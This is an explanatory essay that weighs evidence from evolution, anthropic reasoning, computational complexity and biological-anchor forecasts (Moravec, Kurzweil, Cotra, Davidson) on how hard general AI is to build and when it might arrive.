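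The two assumptions lead to very different conclusions about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that nearly every suitable planet produces intelligence and that only 1.4 percent do. If she uses self-sampling and takes all evolved intelligent beings as her reference class, her existence does not change these odds, because everyone in the class comes from a planet that produced intelligence either way. If she also accepts self-indication, the first hypothesis becomes about 70 times as likely as the second. For Hard Intelligence the factor would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as likely as its rival, a believer in self-indication should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false.

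Self-indication counts only observers whose situation looks the same as ours, so it does not favour the easiest evolution imaginable. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, few observers would find themselves on a planet as old as Earth with no aliens in sight. But self-indication still makes the probability that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve negligible, which is a strong conclusion about biology to reach without examining any organism. It also implies that anyone who assigns even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us should become certain of it. Some defenders accept such results, and self-sampling has its own problem, because its answer can depend on the choice of reference class. Since this dispute is unsettled, the most useful evidence is evidence that supports easy evolution even without self-indication.

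### Octopuses and crows

Under self-sampling, a trait is good evidence about difficulty if observers could have existed without it. Shulman and Bostrom use echolocation as an example. Suppose echolocation is equally likely to exist on 1 percent or on 100 percent of planets with observers. People did not need bats to exist, so finding echolocation on Earth makes the 100 percent figure 100 times as likely as the 1 percent figure.

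Intelligent abilities such as tool use evolved several times on Earth, so they probably did not require extraordinary luck once nervous systems existed. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses went on to evolve extensive nervous systems, and they can remember, communicate visually and use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves and deceive other birds that might steal their food. One crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

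In slides for a talk, Shulman gives three possible explanations. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily. The hard step may be from a crow's or chimpanzee's intelligence to ours. Or the worm-like ancestor may have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend, in which case all its descendants benefited from the same luck.

The last possibility is hard to rule out. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use proteins called opsins, and they share some regulatory genes that their common ancestor already had. Octopuses and crows likewise inherited neurons, which apparently evolved only once. This matters more for AI because engineers do not yet know everything important about neurons, as the simulations of worms show.

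The hard step might also lie between animals and people. A crow's brain could be like a chess program, which is very good at what it does but hard to develop into anything more general. No other living species has reached the human level, but this is only weak evidence that the step is hard, because humans may have prevented it. Humans drove many species to extinction and are now the dominant tool-users. The first species to reach this level on any planet might do the same, and so find no rivals even if intelligence evolves easily.

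### Counting the hard steps

The timing of evolution on Earth provides another kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that intelligence had appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of 10 billion years. He saw no reason for the two timescales to be similar, because the speed of evolution and the life of a star depend on unrelated processes. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we would expect to live on a younger Earth. If it usually took about as long as the Sun lasts, that would be a remarkable coincidence. Carter preferred a third explanation, that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than any star allows. Most planets then never produce it, and the few that do probably produce it late in the time available.

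Carter supposed that evolution had to pass through one or more hard steps. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) he defines a hard step as one that is "against the odds within the allowed time". If there are *n* such steps, the chance of completing them all by time *t* grows in proportion to *tⁿ*. On a successful planet that stays habitable for a time *L*, the average time left after the last step is

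*L ÷ (n + 1)*

Carter first proposed one or two hard steps, because he thought Earth would stay habitable for billions more years. Later models suggested the brightening Sun would end complex life in about a billion years. If the habitable period is 5.5 billion years and 1.1 billion remain, the formula gives four steps. Carter revised his estimate to five or six. The data do not fix the number precisely, and one later analysis found that up to 12 steps would be statistically acceptable.

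The dates contain information about the number of hard steps but little about how hard they were. Shulman and Bostrom quote an analogy from the economist Robin Hanson that shows why. Someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and you hear about the attempt only if it succeeds. On average, the three hardest locks would take one hour, ten hours and 100 hours, but in one successful attempt they took between about 15 and 19 minutes each. A lock that normally took a million years would take a similar time in a successful attempt, because any attempt in which it took longer than an hour would have failed.

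The model does rule out some ways in which intelligence could be hard. With seven hard steps, the chance that the last would come as early as it did on Earth is (4.4 ÷ 5.5)⁷, or about 21 percent, but with hundreds of steps it is practically zero. Two hard steps are also unlikely to have happened close together. With five steps in 5.5 billion years, the chance that the last two fell within 6 million years of each other is only about half a percent. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has happened since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, about 6 million years ago, although a single step could still be almost impossibly hard.

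#### How unlikely the steps might be

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, tried to estimate how hard the steps were. They considered up to four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They first assumed they knew almost nothing about how long each usually takes, so they gave equal weight to every tenfold range of average times between 10⁻¹⁴ billion years, roughly the time a bacterium needs to divide, and 10¹⁰ billion years. Then they updated these weights using the dates when the transitions happened on Earth, and corrected for the observation selection effect by dividing by the chance that all the transitions would finish in time.

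After that division, the dates are evidence against very short average times but not against very long ones. A step that usually takes a million years should not have taken a billion. But if *n* steps each take an average time *β* that is much longer than *L*, the probability density of any particular set of dates is about 1/*βⁿ*, and the chance that all the steps finish in time is about *Lⁿ*/(*n*!*βⁿ*). Dividing the first by the second cancels *β* and leaves *n*!/*Lⁿ*, so the dates fit an average of a trillion years as well as they fit an average of a trillion trillion.

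The table shows the probability they assigned to combinations of average times that would give an Earth-like planet more than a given chance of producing intelligence.

| Transitions included | Above 1%, before the dates | Above 1%, after | Above 1 in a trillion, before | Above 1 in a trillion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 66% | 25% |
| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% | 51% | 5.9% |
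| All four | 18% | 0.03% | 39% | 1.4% |

These figures depend heavily on the upper limit. The dates rule out most of the short average times, so belief shifts to the long ones, and a limit of 10¹⁰ billion years allows about ten tenfold ranges of those. With a limit of about 40 billion years in the three-step model, a tenth of the belief would go to average times that gave intelligence more than a 10 percent chance. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a low limit unreasonable, because a transition might require a rare combination of many parts. They point out that a protein with 300 links could take more than 10²⁸⁵ shapes, far too many to try at random. Real proteins still fold within seconds, because evolution has favoured sequences whose physics guides them to the right shape. The group replies that before life began, nothing had prepared a similar path for the transition. The example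 shows why a transition could be astronomically unlikely, but also why counting combinations can greatly exaggerate its difficulty.

Finding a second independent origin of life or of complex cells would rule out the longest average times for that transition, and accepting the self-indication assumption would reverse the group's conclusion. The model also predicts that planets around red dwarfs are poor places for complex life. These small stars last about a trillion years, so nearly all observers would live around them if their planets were as suitable as Earth.

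General AI could be fairly easy to build even if intelligent life is extremely rare, because the hard steps in evolution may have come before nervous systems. Engineers have electricity and computers, so they do not need to repeat the origin of life or invent the complex cell. The group's four members include Sandberg and Drexler, whose own arguments from nature are consistent with this result, since something rare in nature is still physically possible. The most important transition for AI is the last one, from animal brains to human ones, and the dates are consistent with one hard step there.

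### Waiting for oxygen

Carter wrote that it was hard to think of any particular reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, reply that Earth historians can easily think of several. They suggest that there may have been no hard steps and evolution had to wait for the planet to change.

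Oxygen is the main example. The air contained almost none until about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and oxygen settled near its modern level only about 400 million years ago. People living permanently at high altitude need a little over half the modern level, so Earth has reliably suited humans for only about the last 9 percent of its history. Open fires need about 88 percent of the modern level, so an industrial civilisation could hardly have begun much earlier. Complex cells and animals also needed some oxygen, though scientists disagree about how long animals had to wait for it.

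Mills and colleagues also question whether the candidate steps happened only once. Some may have happened several times, with all but one of the resulting lineages dying out. Plants and algae get their energy from structures descended from captured bacteria, and biologists long thought this capture was unique, until they found that an amoeba had captured different photosynthetic bacteria about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of its kind are known. If a similarly small group had died out a billion years ago, nobody today would be likely to recognise that such a capture had occurred. In other cases, the first lineage to succeed may have prevented later ones from doing so. Early life, for example, may have eaten or outcompeted any newcomers, and the oxygen it eventually released destroyed the conditions in which life began.

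The dates fit both accounts. The five most popular candidates for hard steps (life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans) are about 0.84 billion years apart on average, and the longest gaps are only two or three times the shortest. Carter's model predicts roughly even spacing, but a slowly changing planet could also produce it. Mills and co-authors do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. They admit that the environmental changes might have been unlikely, in which case the hard steps would be geological rather than biological.

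Snyder-Beattie's group had already tested a simple version of the oxygen explanation by assuming that the last two transitions were impossible until conditions allowed them. The assumption made fast transitions more plausible, but more than 60 percent of the probability still went to average times so long that intelligence had less than one chance in a trillion of evolving. This result again depends on allowing extremely long averages. Telescopes may provide better evidence. If Mills and colleagues are right, atmospheres like those of Earth's different eras should be common on Earth-like planets, and older planets should tend to have more oxygen.

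If low oxygen accounts for most of the 4 billion years before humans appeared, that span is a poor measure of how hard intelligence is to find. That helps the evolutionary argument, since engineers do not have to wait for oxygen to rise. But removing the delay would not make the search easy. Even with plentiful oxygen, evolution took about 400 million years to produce humans, and only one living species has built a technological civilisation.

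### Is it intractable to learn a mind from data?

A different objection comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. Theorists call a problem intractable if these requirements grow extremely fast whatever method is used. A situation described by 300 yes-or-no facts, for instance, has 2³⁰⁰ possible versions, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could learn to handle it by storing an answer for each version.

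In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed to prove that creating human-like AI by learning from data is intractable. Their objection differs from Penrose's, because they find it useful to regard human cognition as a form of computation. They argue that even if a program for a mind exists, nobody can feasibly find it by learning from data.

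Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out their formal problem before criticising the proof. An imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, can draw examples from a distribution *D*. Each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person did in it. She must find a program *A*, with a description no longer than a given length *K*, such that

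*Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)*

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B_s* is the set of acceptable behaviours in situation *s*, and *n* measures the size of the problem. The program would score |*B_s*|/|*B*| by acting at random, and it only has to beat that by a margin *ε(n)*. This margin may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Dr Ingenia may sometimes fail, as long as her chance of success shrinks no faster than that. If even these very low standards were out of reach, a faithful copy of human behaviour would be too.

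The proof compares this task with a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, someone can sample pairs from a distribution, each made up of a string of *n* bits and a single answer bit. They are guaranteed that either a short, efficient program predicts every answer correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and they must decide which is true. A result that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 implies that this problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for NP-hard problems.

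Suppose Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method. She could give it examples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program clearly beat a coin toss, a perfect predictor must exist, and if it did not, there is probably none. She would have efficiently solved a problem that most experts think has no efficient solution, so van Rooij's group conclude that her method cannot exist. The abstract of a talk on the paper, on the Society for Mathematical Psychology's website, calls the AI systems that people build in the short run "at best decoys".

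#### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy locates the error in the distribution *D*. The informal argument uses *D* to describe how people behave, but the proof lets it be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including meaningless puzzles designed to be unlearnable. A method might learn human behaviour well but fail on the puzzles. It would then not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so there would be no contradiction. The proof shows that no efficient method can learn every distribution that can be sampled efficiently, which computer scientists already knew in broad terms.

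He shows that the proof, if it were sound, would also rule out tasks that computers already do. Nothing in its mathematics is specific to people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels on the ImageNet photographs", a standard test of image recognition. Learning to predict those labels would then be intractable too, but neural networks learned to do it more than a decade ago. The same reasoning would make it intractable to learn whether an image is darker or lighter than a fixed level, which is trivial. A hard general problem can have easy special cases, and the proof does not show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

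Van Rooij's group say that giving Dr Ingenia idealised conditions makes their result a reliable lower bound on the real difficulty. Guerzhoy answers that they made her task easier in some ways but may have made it harder by requiring her to cope with distributions unrelated to people. A 2024 notice in Neerlandistiek for a lecture by van Rooij states the theorem more modestly, as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Practical machine learning depends on such assumptions. For example, image-recognition networks have a structure that suits natural images, which makes them much easier to train on photographs than methods without such a structure.

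Someone could try to repair the proof by defining human behaviour mathematically and showing that it is hard to learn. Guerzhoy considers one way to do this, based on the fact that people can carry out many algorithms with pen and paper, including some whose results no learner could predict from inputs and outputs alone. Encrypting a message with a secret random key is an extreme example. But failing to guess a secret key doesn't show that a system lacks human-like intelligence, and many other algorithms could become much easier to learn if the training data included the steps people write down. No repaired proof appears to have been published, although writers on AI and psychology still cite the original for the claim that AI systems cannot reliably approximate human behaviour across domains. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees that nobody has shown general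 AI to be inevitable.

#### Whether evolution is a counterexample

Evolution does not refute the theorem, because it solved a different problem. The theorem concerns a method that works for every distribution in a very large class, whereas evolution only had to produce animals that could survive on Earth. Evolution also had no examples of human behaviour to learn from; bodies and brains varied, and the variants that left more offspring spread. Intractability describes how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, so a single success at one size cannot disprove it.

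The observation selection effect also weakens evolution's success as evidence against the broader claim that no feasible search could find a mind. Even if evolution failed to produce a mind on almost every planet, we would still live on one where it succeeded.

Children are better evidence. They watch what people do in various situations and learn to behave similarly, which is close to the task that van Rooij's group describe informally. The observation selection effect guarantees that some people learned to think, but not that nearly every child would. Something that starts with a human brain and body can therefore learn human-like behaviour in a reasonable time.

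Van Rooij's group could accept this and reply that a newborn brain already has the right biases, which evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find. An engineer would have to find biases that do the same job in a machine. The theorem does not show how hard that is, and neither does the example of children, who inherit the biases evolution found.

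## Turning the natural example into a date

Brains and their evolution do not show how long engineers will take to make a mind, so forecasters who want a date also estimate two things: how much of some resource a mind needs, and how fast people are gaining access to it. They have nearly always chosen computation as the resource, because engineers can measure it and its price has fallen for decades. A quantity measured in nature and used this way, such as the number of operations a brain performs each second, is called a biological anchor.

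### Moravec and Kurzweil

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Hans Moravec recalls that he began by comparing the brain's switching speed with that of computer circuits, which gave an estimate of about 10¹² operations a second. AI researchers at the time used machines a million times slower, and the estimate struck people as horribly pessimistic. But transistors were becoming a hundred times cheaper every decade. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, from 1978, he concluded that engineers could close the gap in ten years and achieve human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade".

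He later replaced the count of switches with a comparison between the eye and robot vision. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes

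*1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second*

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec estimates that matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second. This assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. It allows only about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec admits is probably too few to simulate one. He was estimating the computing power needed for efficient programs that do the same job as groups of neurons, not for an emulation.

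Moravec checks his estimate of the brain's computing power against the chess computer Deep Blue, which played about as well as Garry Kasparov with a thirtieth of that power. Moravec finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, so an estimate ten times higher or lower could have passed the same test.

Some supercomputers in 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of Moravec's target. He thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person, so he asked when the hardware would cost about $1,000. Computing power per dollar was then growing roughly a thousandfold every ten years, and he extended that trend to arrive at a date in the 2020s.

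Ray Kurzweil used the same method with a higher figure. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) recalls Kurzweil's 2001 calculation that a brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and that a $1,000 computer would match it in 2023. On Edge, Kurzweil gave 2020 for the hardware, about 2030 for the software, and perhaps 2040 or 2050 for when machine intelligence would dominate.

The hardware forecasts were fairly accurate. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec expected supercomputers to reach 10¹³ operations a second by 2010, and Japan's Earth Simulator passed that speed in 2002. A graphics card that cost $1,000 in 2025 could do about 5 × 10¹³ ordinary calculations a second, and several times more at the lower precision that suits neural networks. That is close to the 10¹⁴ that Moravec expected by the 2020s, though well short of Kurzweil's figure.

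The forecasts of intelligence did worse. No machine matched a person in the 1980s, or in 2010, when *Mind Children* had led readers to expect it. The $1,000 card can run useful language models, but companies trained the leading models of 2025 on tens of thousands of more powerful chips. Moravec partly foresaw this. He expected big computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, to do the learning, and the results to be copied into each robot. But he based his date on the cost of running a mind and did not estimate the cost of training one.

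Kurzweil did allow extra time for software. He argued that the brain's initial design cannot be extremely complex, because the human genome contains only about 23 million bytes of useful information once the repetition is removed. This is a reason to hope for a short program, but the genome depends on a cell that already has the machinery to read it, and the child then learns for years. The size of the genome also gives no basis for predicting that the software will take ten years rather than fifty.

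#### How uncertain the brain's computation is

Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy gives the most careful estimate of the brain's computation. He compared several methods. One is to count the signals that cross synapses and estimate how many operations each needs. Another is to scale up from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, as Moravec had done with the retina. A third is to use physics to calculate the most computation a 20-watt organ could perform.

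Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed at under 10 percent. Many of his estimates fell between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷, a 10,000-fold range. How much this range matters for a date depends on how fast computing grows. It amounts to 33 years if the price of computation halves every two and a half years, but only four years if the effective supply grows about tenfold a year, as it did in the early 2020s by some estimates.

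### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, tried to correct Moravec's omission by estimating how much computation training would take. She was forecasting "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Her post *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) warned that the numbers were "very much in flux". Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, nevertheless wrote in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* that he found her forecast the most informative.

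According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, Cotra treated the brain as a "proof of concept" that whatever computation "trained" it can train a general intelligence. Since people can disagree about what counts as training a brain, she used six anchors and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | What it takes from nature | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation by one brain from birth to maturity | 5% |
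| Neural network, short tasks | A brain-sized network, with feedback every few seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium tasks | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long tasks | The same, with feedback after months or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | Computation by all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% |
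| None | All the anchors are too low | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from the number of operations a brain performs over 30 years. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for about 10⁹ seconds, the total is 10²⁴. Cotra expected engineers to need more than this at the first attempt. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives her median for this anchor as about 10²⁸ and notes that human-made things are often less efficient than natural ones.

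For the neural-network anchors, she estimated how many examples a network as large as a brain would need. The approximate formula is

*operations = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples*

Suppose the network performs 10¹⁶ operations a second and needs 10¹³ examples, the number in Yudkowsky's account of the report. If each example takes one second, training takes 10²⁹ operations. If each takes an hour, the total is about 4 × 10³², and if each takes a year, about 3 × 10³⁶. In this estimate, biology determines only the size of the network. The number of examples comes from experiments on how artificial networks learn, and the length of an example depends on a judgement about which kind of task matters.

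#### The computation in evolution

The evolution anchor counts every operation in every nervous system that contributed to the search for a human brain. Most animals are tiny worms, so one can approximate the total with round numbers for them alone:

*10²¹ worms × 10⁴ operations per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ operations*

The last number is the time since nervous systems appeared, several hundred million years. The second number is much less certain. It works out to about 30 operations a second for each of a worm's 302 neurons, whereas a human brain at 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 10,000 per neuron. Using the human rate for worms raises the total to more than 10⁴³. Including insects raises it further, because there are perhaps 10¹⁹ of them with around 100,000 neurons each, which is several times as many neurons as the worms have in total. Changes like these can explain why Yudkowsky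 remembers a figure of 10⁴³ from about 2006 and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, gives 10⁴⁵.

Evolution's estimated total computation may overstate what building general AI requires, because much of evolution had nothing to do with intelligence. It may also understate it, because evolution on Earth may have been unusually lucky and the total leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings. Reasoning from evolutionary effort also misled the newspaper editors who predicted in 1903 that a flying machine would take at least a million years. Cotra used the figure more cautiously, as one of the highest possible requirements.

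#### From operations to years

With the anchors in place, the forecast is a calculation:

1. Give each anchor a range of possible training costs, using the methods of 2020.
2. Combine the ranges according to the weights.
3. Lower the costs each year to allow for better algorithms.
4. Estimate how much computation the best-funded project could buy each year, by dividing its budget by the price of an operation.
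5. For each year, read off the probability that the project could afford the training run.

Cotra expected the budget for the largest training run to reach about a billion dollars in 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's output. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years. These forecasts give the date when a project could afford to train the system, but building it could take longer.

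The report gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. In August 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040, with a 15 percent chance by 2030 and 35 percent by 2036. She had come to think that systems trained on fairly short tasks might be able to automate AI research, a lower bar than she had first imagined.

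#### What went wrong

In his 2026 retrospective, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten finds that Cotra was nearly right about spending and the price of chips but badly wrong about algorithms. He takes his numbers from a 2025 review by John Crox, who used data collected by Epoch AI. Cotra expected the effective supply of computation, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She expected algorithms alone to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but they became about three times as efficient.

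Cotra had said she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. According to her main source, matching AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019, a halving every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because researchers could not yet aim directly at transformative AI, as they could at a narrow test like this one. Later studies found that the rate of progress depends heavily on the task and is much faster at the frontier of AI than on an old test where most of the easy improvements have already been made.

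A simplified calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took roughly 10²³ operations to train. Suppose transformative AI needs 10³⁵ with 2020 methods, or 10¹² times as many. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would close that gap in about 22 years, in the early 2040s. Growth of 10.7-fold a year would close it in about 12 years, in 2032. Cotra's date was later than the first figure because she expected growth in spending to slow. When Crox put the newer numbers into a 2023 model that Tom Davidson had built on Cotra's, the result was 2030.

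Alexander concludes that the anchors held up well. He points out that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network that works on tasks of hours to days, barely changes the result. But he is comparing an old forecast with newer ones, and the corrected model's agreement with what many forecasters now expect does not show that it is right. Until somebody builds transformative AI, nobody can say whether 10³⁵ operations was a good estimate of the requirement, and data on the growth of computing cannot settle the question.

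GPT-4 provides a weak test of the lifetime anchor. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, some 20 times as many as a brain performs in 30 years. GPT-4 was plainly not a general AI, so a human lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the methods of 2023. This is evidence against the raw figure but not against Cotra's adjusted one, which is hundreds of times higher again.

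In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra had used single values for the rate of progress in prices and algorithms rather than ranges, which made the model overconfident. His *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* changes several inputs and puts most of the probability between 2025 and 2040. At least one other reader adjusted the inputs in 2020 and got a median of about 2030. A sceptic can fairly question the value of a method that produces 2030 or 2050 depending on who sets the inputs. One answer, from a review posted under Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines*, is that she provided a framework in which people could state their disagreements. Someone who thinks that data matters more than computation, for example, can raise the estimated requirement and see how the date changes.

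### Objections to biological dates

Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, rejects the whole approach. He makes his case in an imaginary dialogue with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others, and he invented most of their lines. He agrees that people will eventually build general AI, partly because brains show that the problem must be solvable, but he denies that we can predict when by measuring brains.

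Yudkowsky's main objection is that brains and computers use resources in very different ways. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that general AI will arrive when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer. He says that comparing operations is no better, and only looks better because we know less about how brains use computation than about how they use energy.

This is too strong, because operations have turned out to be a much better guide than watts. Researchers have found that artificial networks improve in fairly regular ways as they get larger and are trained with more computation, and much of the progress since 2020 came from building bigger data centres. But Yudkowsky is right that this regularity concerns artificial networks. It does not show that they will match a brain once they perform as many operations.

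He also says the date depends on three unknowns: how much computing power people have, how much they know about making minds, and how much computing power a mind requires given that knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph. Since knowledge rarely disappears, the requirement should fall over time, and an estimate based on the most wasteful known method will probably be too high. He says this is why he thought the evolution figure was absurdly large in about 2006, even though he didn't know which better method researchers would discover.

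Cotra's supporters can accept that. They reply that her report was meant to bound the date, not pinpoint it. If computation on the scale of evolution would be enough to produce transformative AI, such AI is likely by the time people can afford that much computation, and a better method would only bring it sooner. The reply works for the evolution anchor but less well for the median of 2052, which many readers took as a best guess.

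Yudkowsky tested the assumed rate of algorithmic progress against the past. If efficiency doubled only every two to three years, it improved about fiftyfold between 2006 and 2021. Researchers should then be able to reproduce any AI achievement of 2021 with the methods of 2006 and fifty times the computing power. He thought this was obviously false, since the methods of 2006 could hardly train networks with many layers. The assumed rate later proved to be the forecast's most mistaken assumption, but his example also suggests a deeper problem with using a steady yearly percentage, which poorly describes discoveries that make possible what no realistic amount of extra computing could have achieved before.

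Yudkowsky expected such a discovery to make the anchors irrelevant. Alexander replies that none had done so by early 2026, because developers had mostly extended the methods Cotra had in mind. Alexander thinks their main innovation, letting models reason at length before answering, was too small to break the trend. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would probably come before the 2050s either way, because researchers would look for a faster route if the existing one was slow. His forecast was better than the report's on the direction of the error.

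Another critic, who writes as Nostalgebraist, complained that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper for decades. If it does, people will eventually be able to afford even the amount of computing that the evolution anchor requires. The assumption was reasonable, and Cotra still had to work out which year it implied. Nostalgebraist's more important criticism turned out to be that she had based her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress on very little evidence.

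#### What the brain's complexity shows

Many people instead conclude from biology that general AI must be a long way off, because the brain is extraordinarily complex, nobody fully understands it, and a child learns a language from far fewer words than a language model needs. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, argues against this by imagining a similar argument about flight. A sceptic around 1900 could have said, correctly, that birds were intricate, that nobody understood how they soared, and that they used very little energy, yet aeroplanes arrived within a few years.

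Kokotajlo argued that evolution tends to produce intricate and puzzling designs whether the job is easy or hard, so an organ's complexity is weak evidence about how hard its job is. Efficiency is also weak evidence, because engineers can often make up for a worse design by using more resources. The Wrights used a more powerful engine, and AI developers use more electricity and text. He thought it mattered more whether engineers had enough of the main ingredients. For flight, that meant engine power for a given weight. For AI, he proposed the size of the network and the amount of training, and noted that both were approaching what a brain has.

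This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that general AI is far off just because the brain is complex. It is less useful as a forecast, because flight, Kokotajlo's example, had been missing only one ingredient. Engineers in 1955 had all the hydrogen they needed for fusion and were still many decades from a fusion power plant. Whether general AI resembles flight or fusion depends on whether network size and training are the main ingredients. The growing abilities of language models since 2021 support Kokotajlo's view that they are, but that evidence comes from machines and does not depend on the example of the brain.

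### Counting years of failure

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tries to forecast general AI without measuring brains or machines. He defines artificial general intelligence as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person learns how much effort researchers have made and that they have not yet succeeded. Davidson asks how likely this person should think success is in the following years.

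He adapts a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the question of whether the Sun will rise tomorrow. Each year of research has the same unknown chance of success, and every failure lowers our estimate of that chance. Laplace's version starts at 50 percent for the first year. That would have made AI about 91 percent likely within ten years of 1956, and it still gives 20 percent between 2020 and 2036. Davidson replaces the 50 percent with a lower first-year probability, *f*. In the simplest form of the rule, after *n* years of failure,

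*P(success in the next year) = 1 ÷ (1/f + n)*

He favours an *f* of about 1/300. There had been 64 years of failure by the start of 2020, so the chance for that year was 1 ÷ (300 + 64), or 1 in 364. The chance of failure was 363/364, then 364/365 for the following year, and so on. Over 16 years nearly everything cancels:

*363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 0.958*

The chance of success by 2036 is therefore about 4.2 percent. An *f* of 1/100 would raise it to 8.9 percent and an *f* of 1/1,000 would lower it to 1.5 percent, so the estimate depends mostly on the first-year probability.

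Davidson chose that probability by comparing general AI with other projects. He thought the most relevant were ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, but allowed for people's tendency to remember successes. With an *f* of 1/300, a project has a 25 percent chance of success in its first century. He also considered famous mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians resolve about 1 in 170 a year, though he doubted that they have much in common with AI.

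In this calculation, the natural example bears only on the word "feasible". It helps to place general AI among projects that physics allows, but it does not affect the number of years. Even so, Davidson's central case gives a 10 percent initial weight to the possibility that general AI is impossible. Biology also affects one of his alternative starting dates. He considers counting failures only from about 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, on the grounds that earlier attempts had little chance.

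Attempts can also be counted by researchers' work or computing power instead of years. Both were growing quickly, so these measures place more attempts before 2036. Under Davidson's central assumptions, the chance of general AI by 2036 was 8 percent when he counted researchers' work and 15 percent when he counted computing power. After combining the methods, he settled on about 8 percent by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent, and 20 percent by 2100.

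His rule also shows that decades of failure are weaker evidence than they may seem. Someone who began with an *f* of 1/300 should have lowered the yearly chance only to 1 in 364 by 2020. To be nearly sure in 2020 that general AI would not arrive by 2036, she would have needed to expect, before research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

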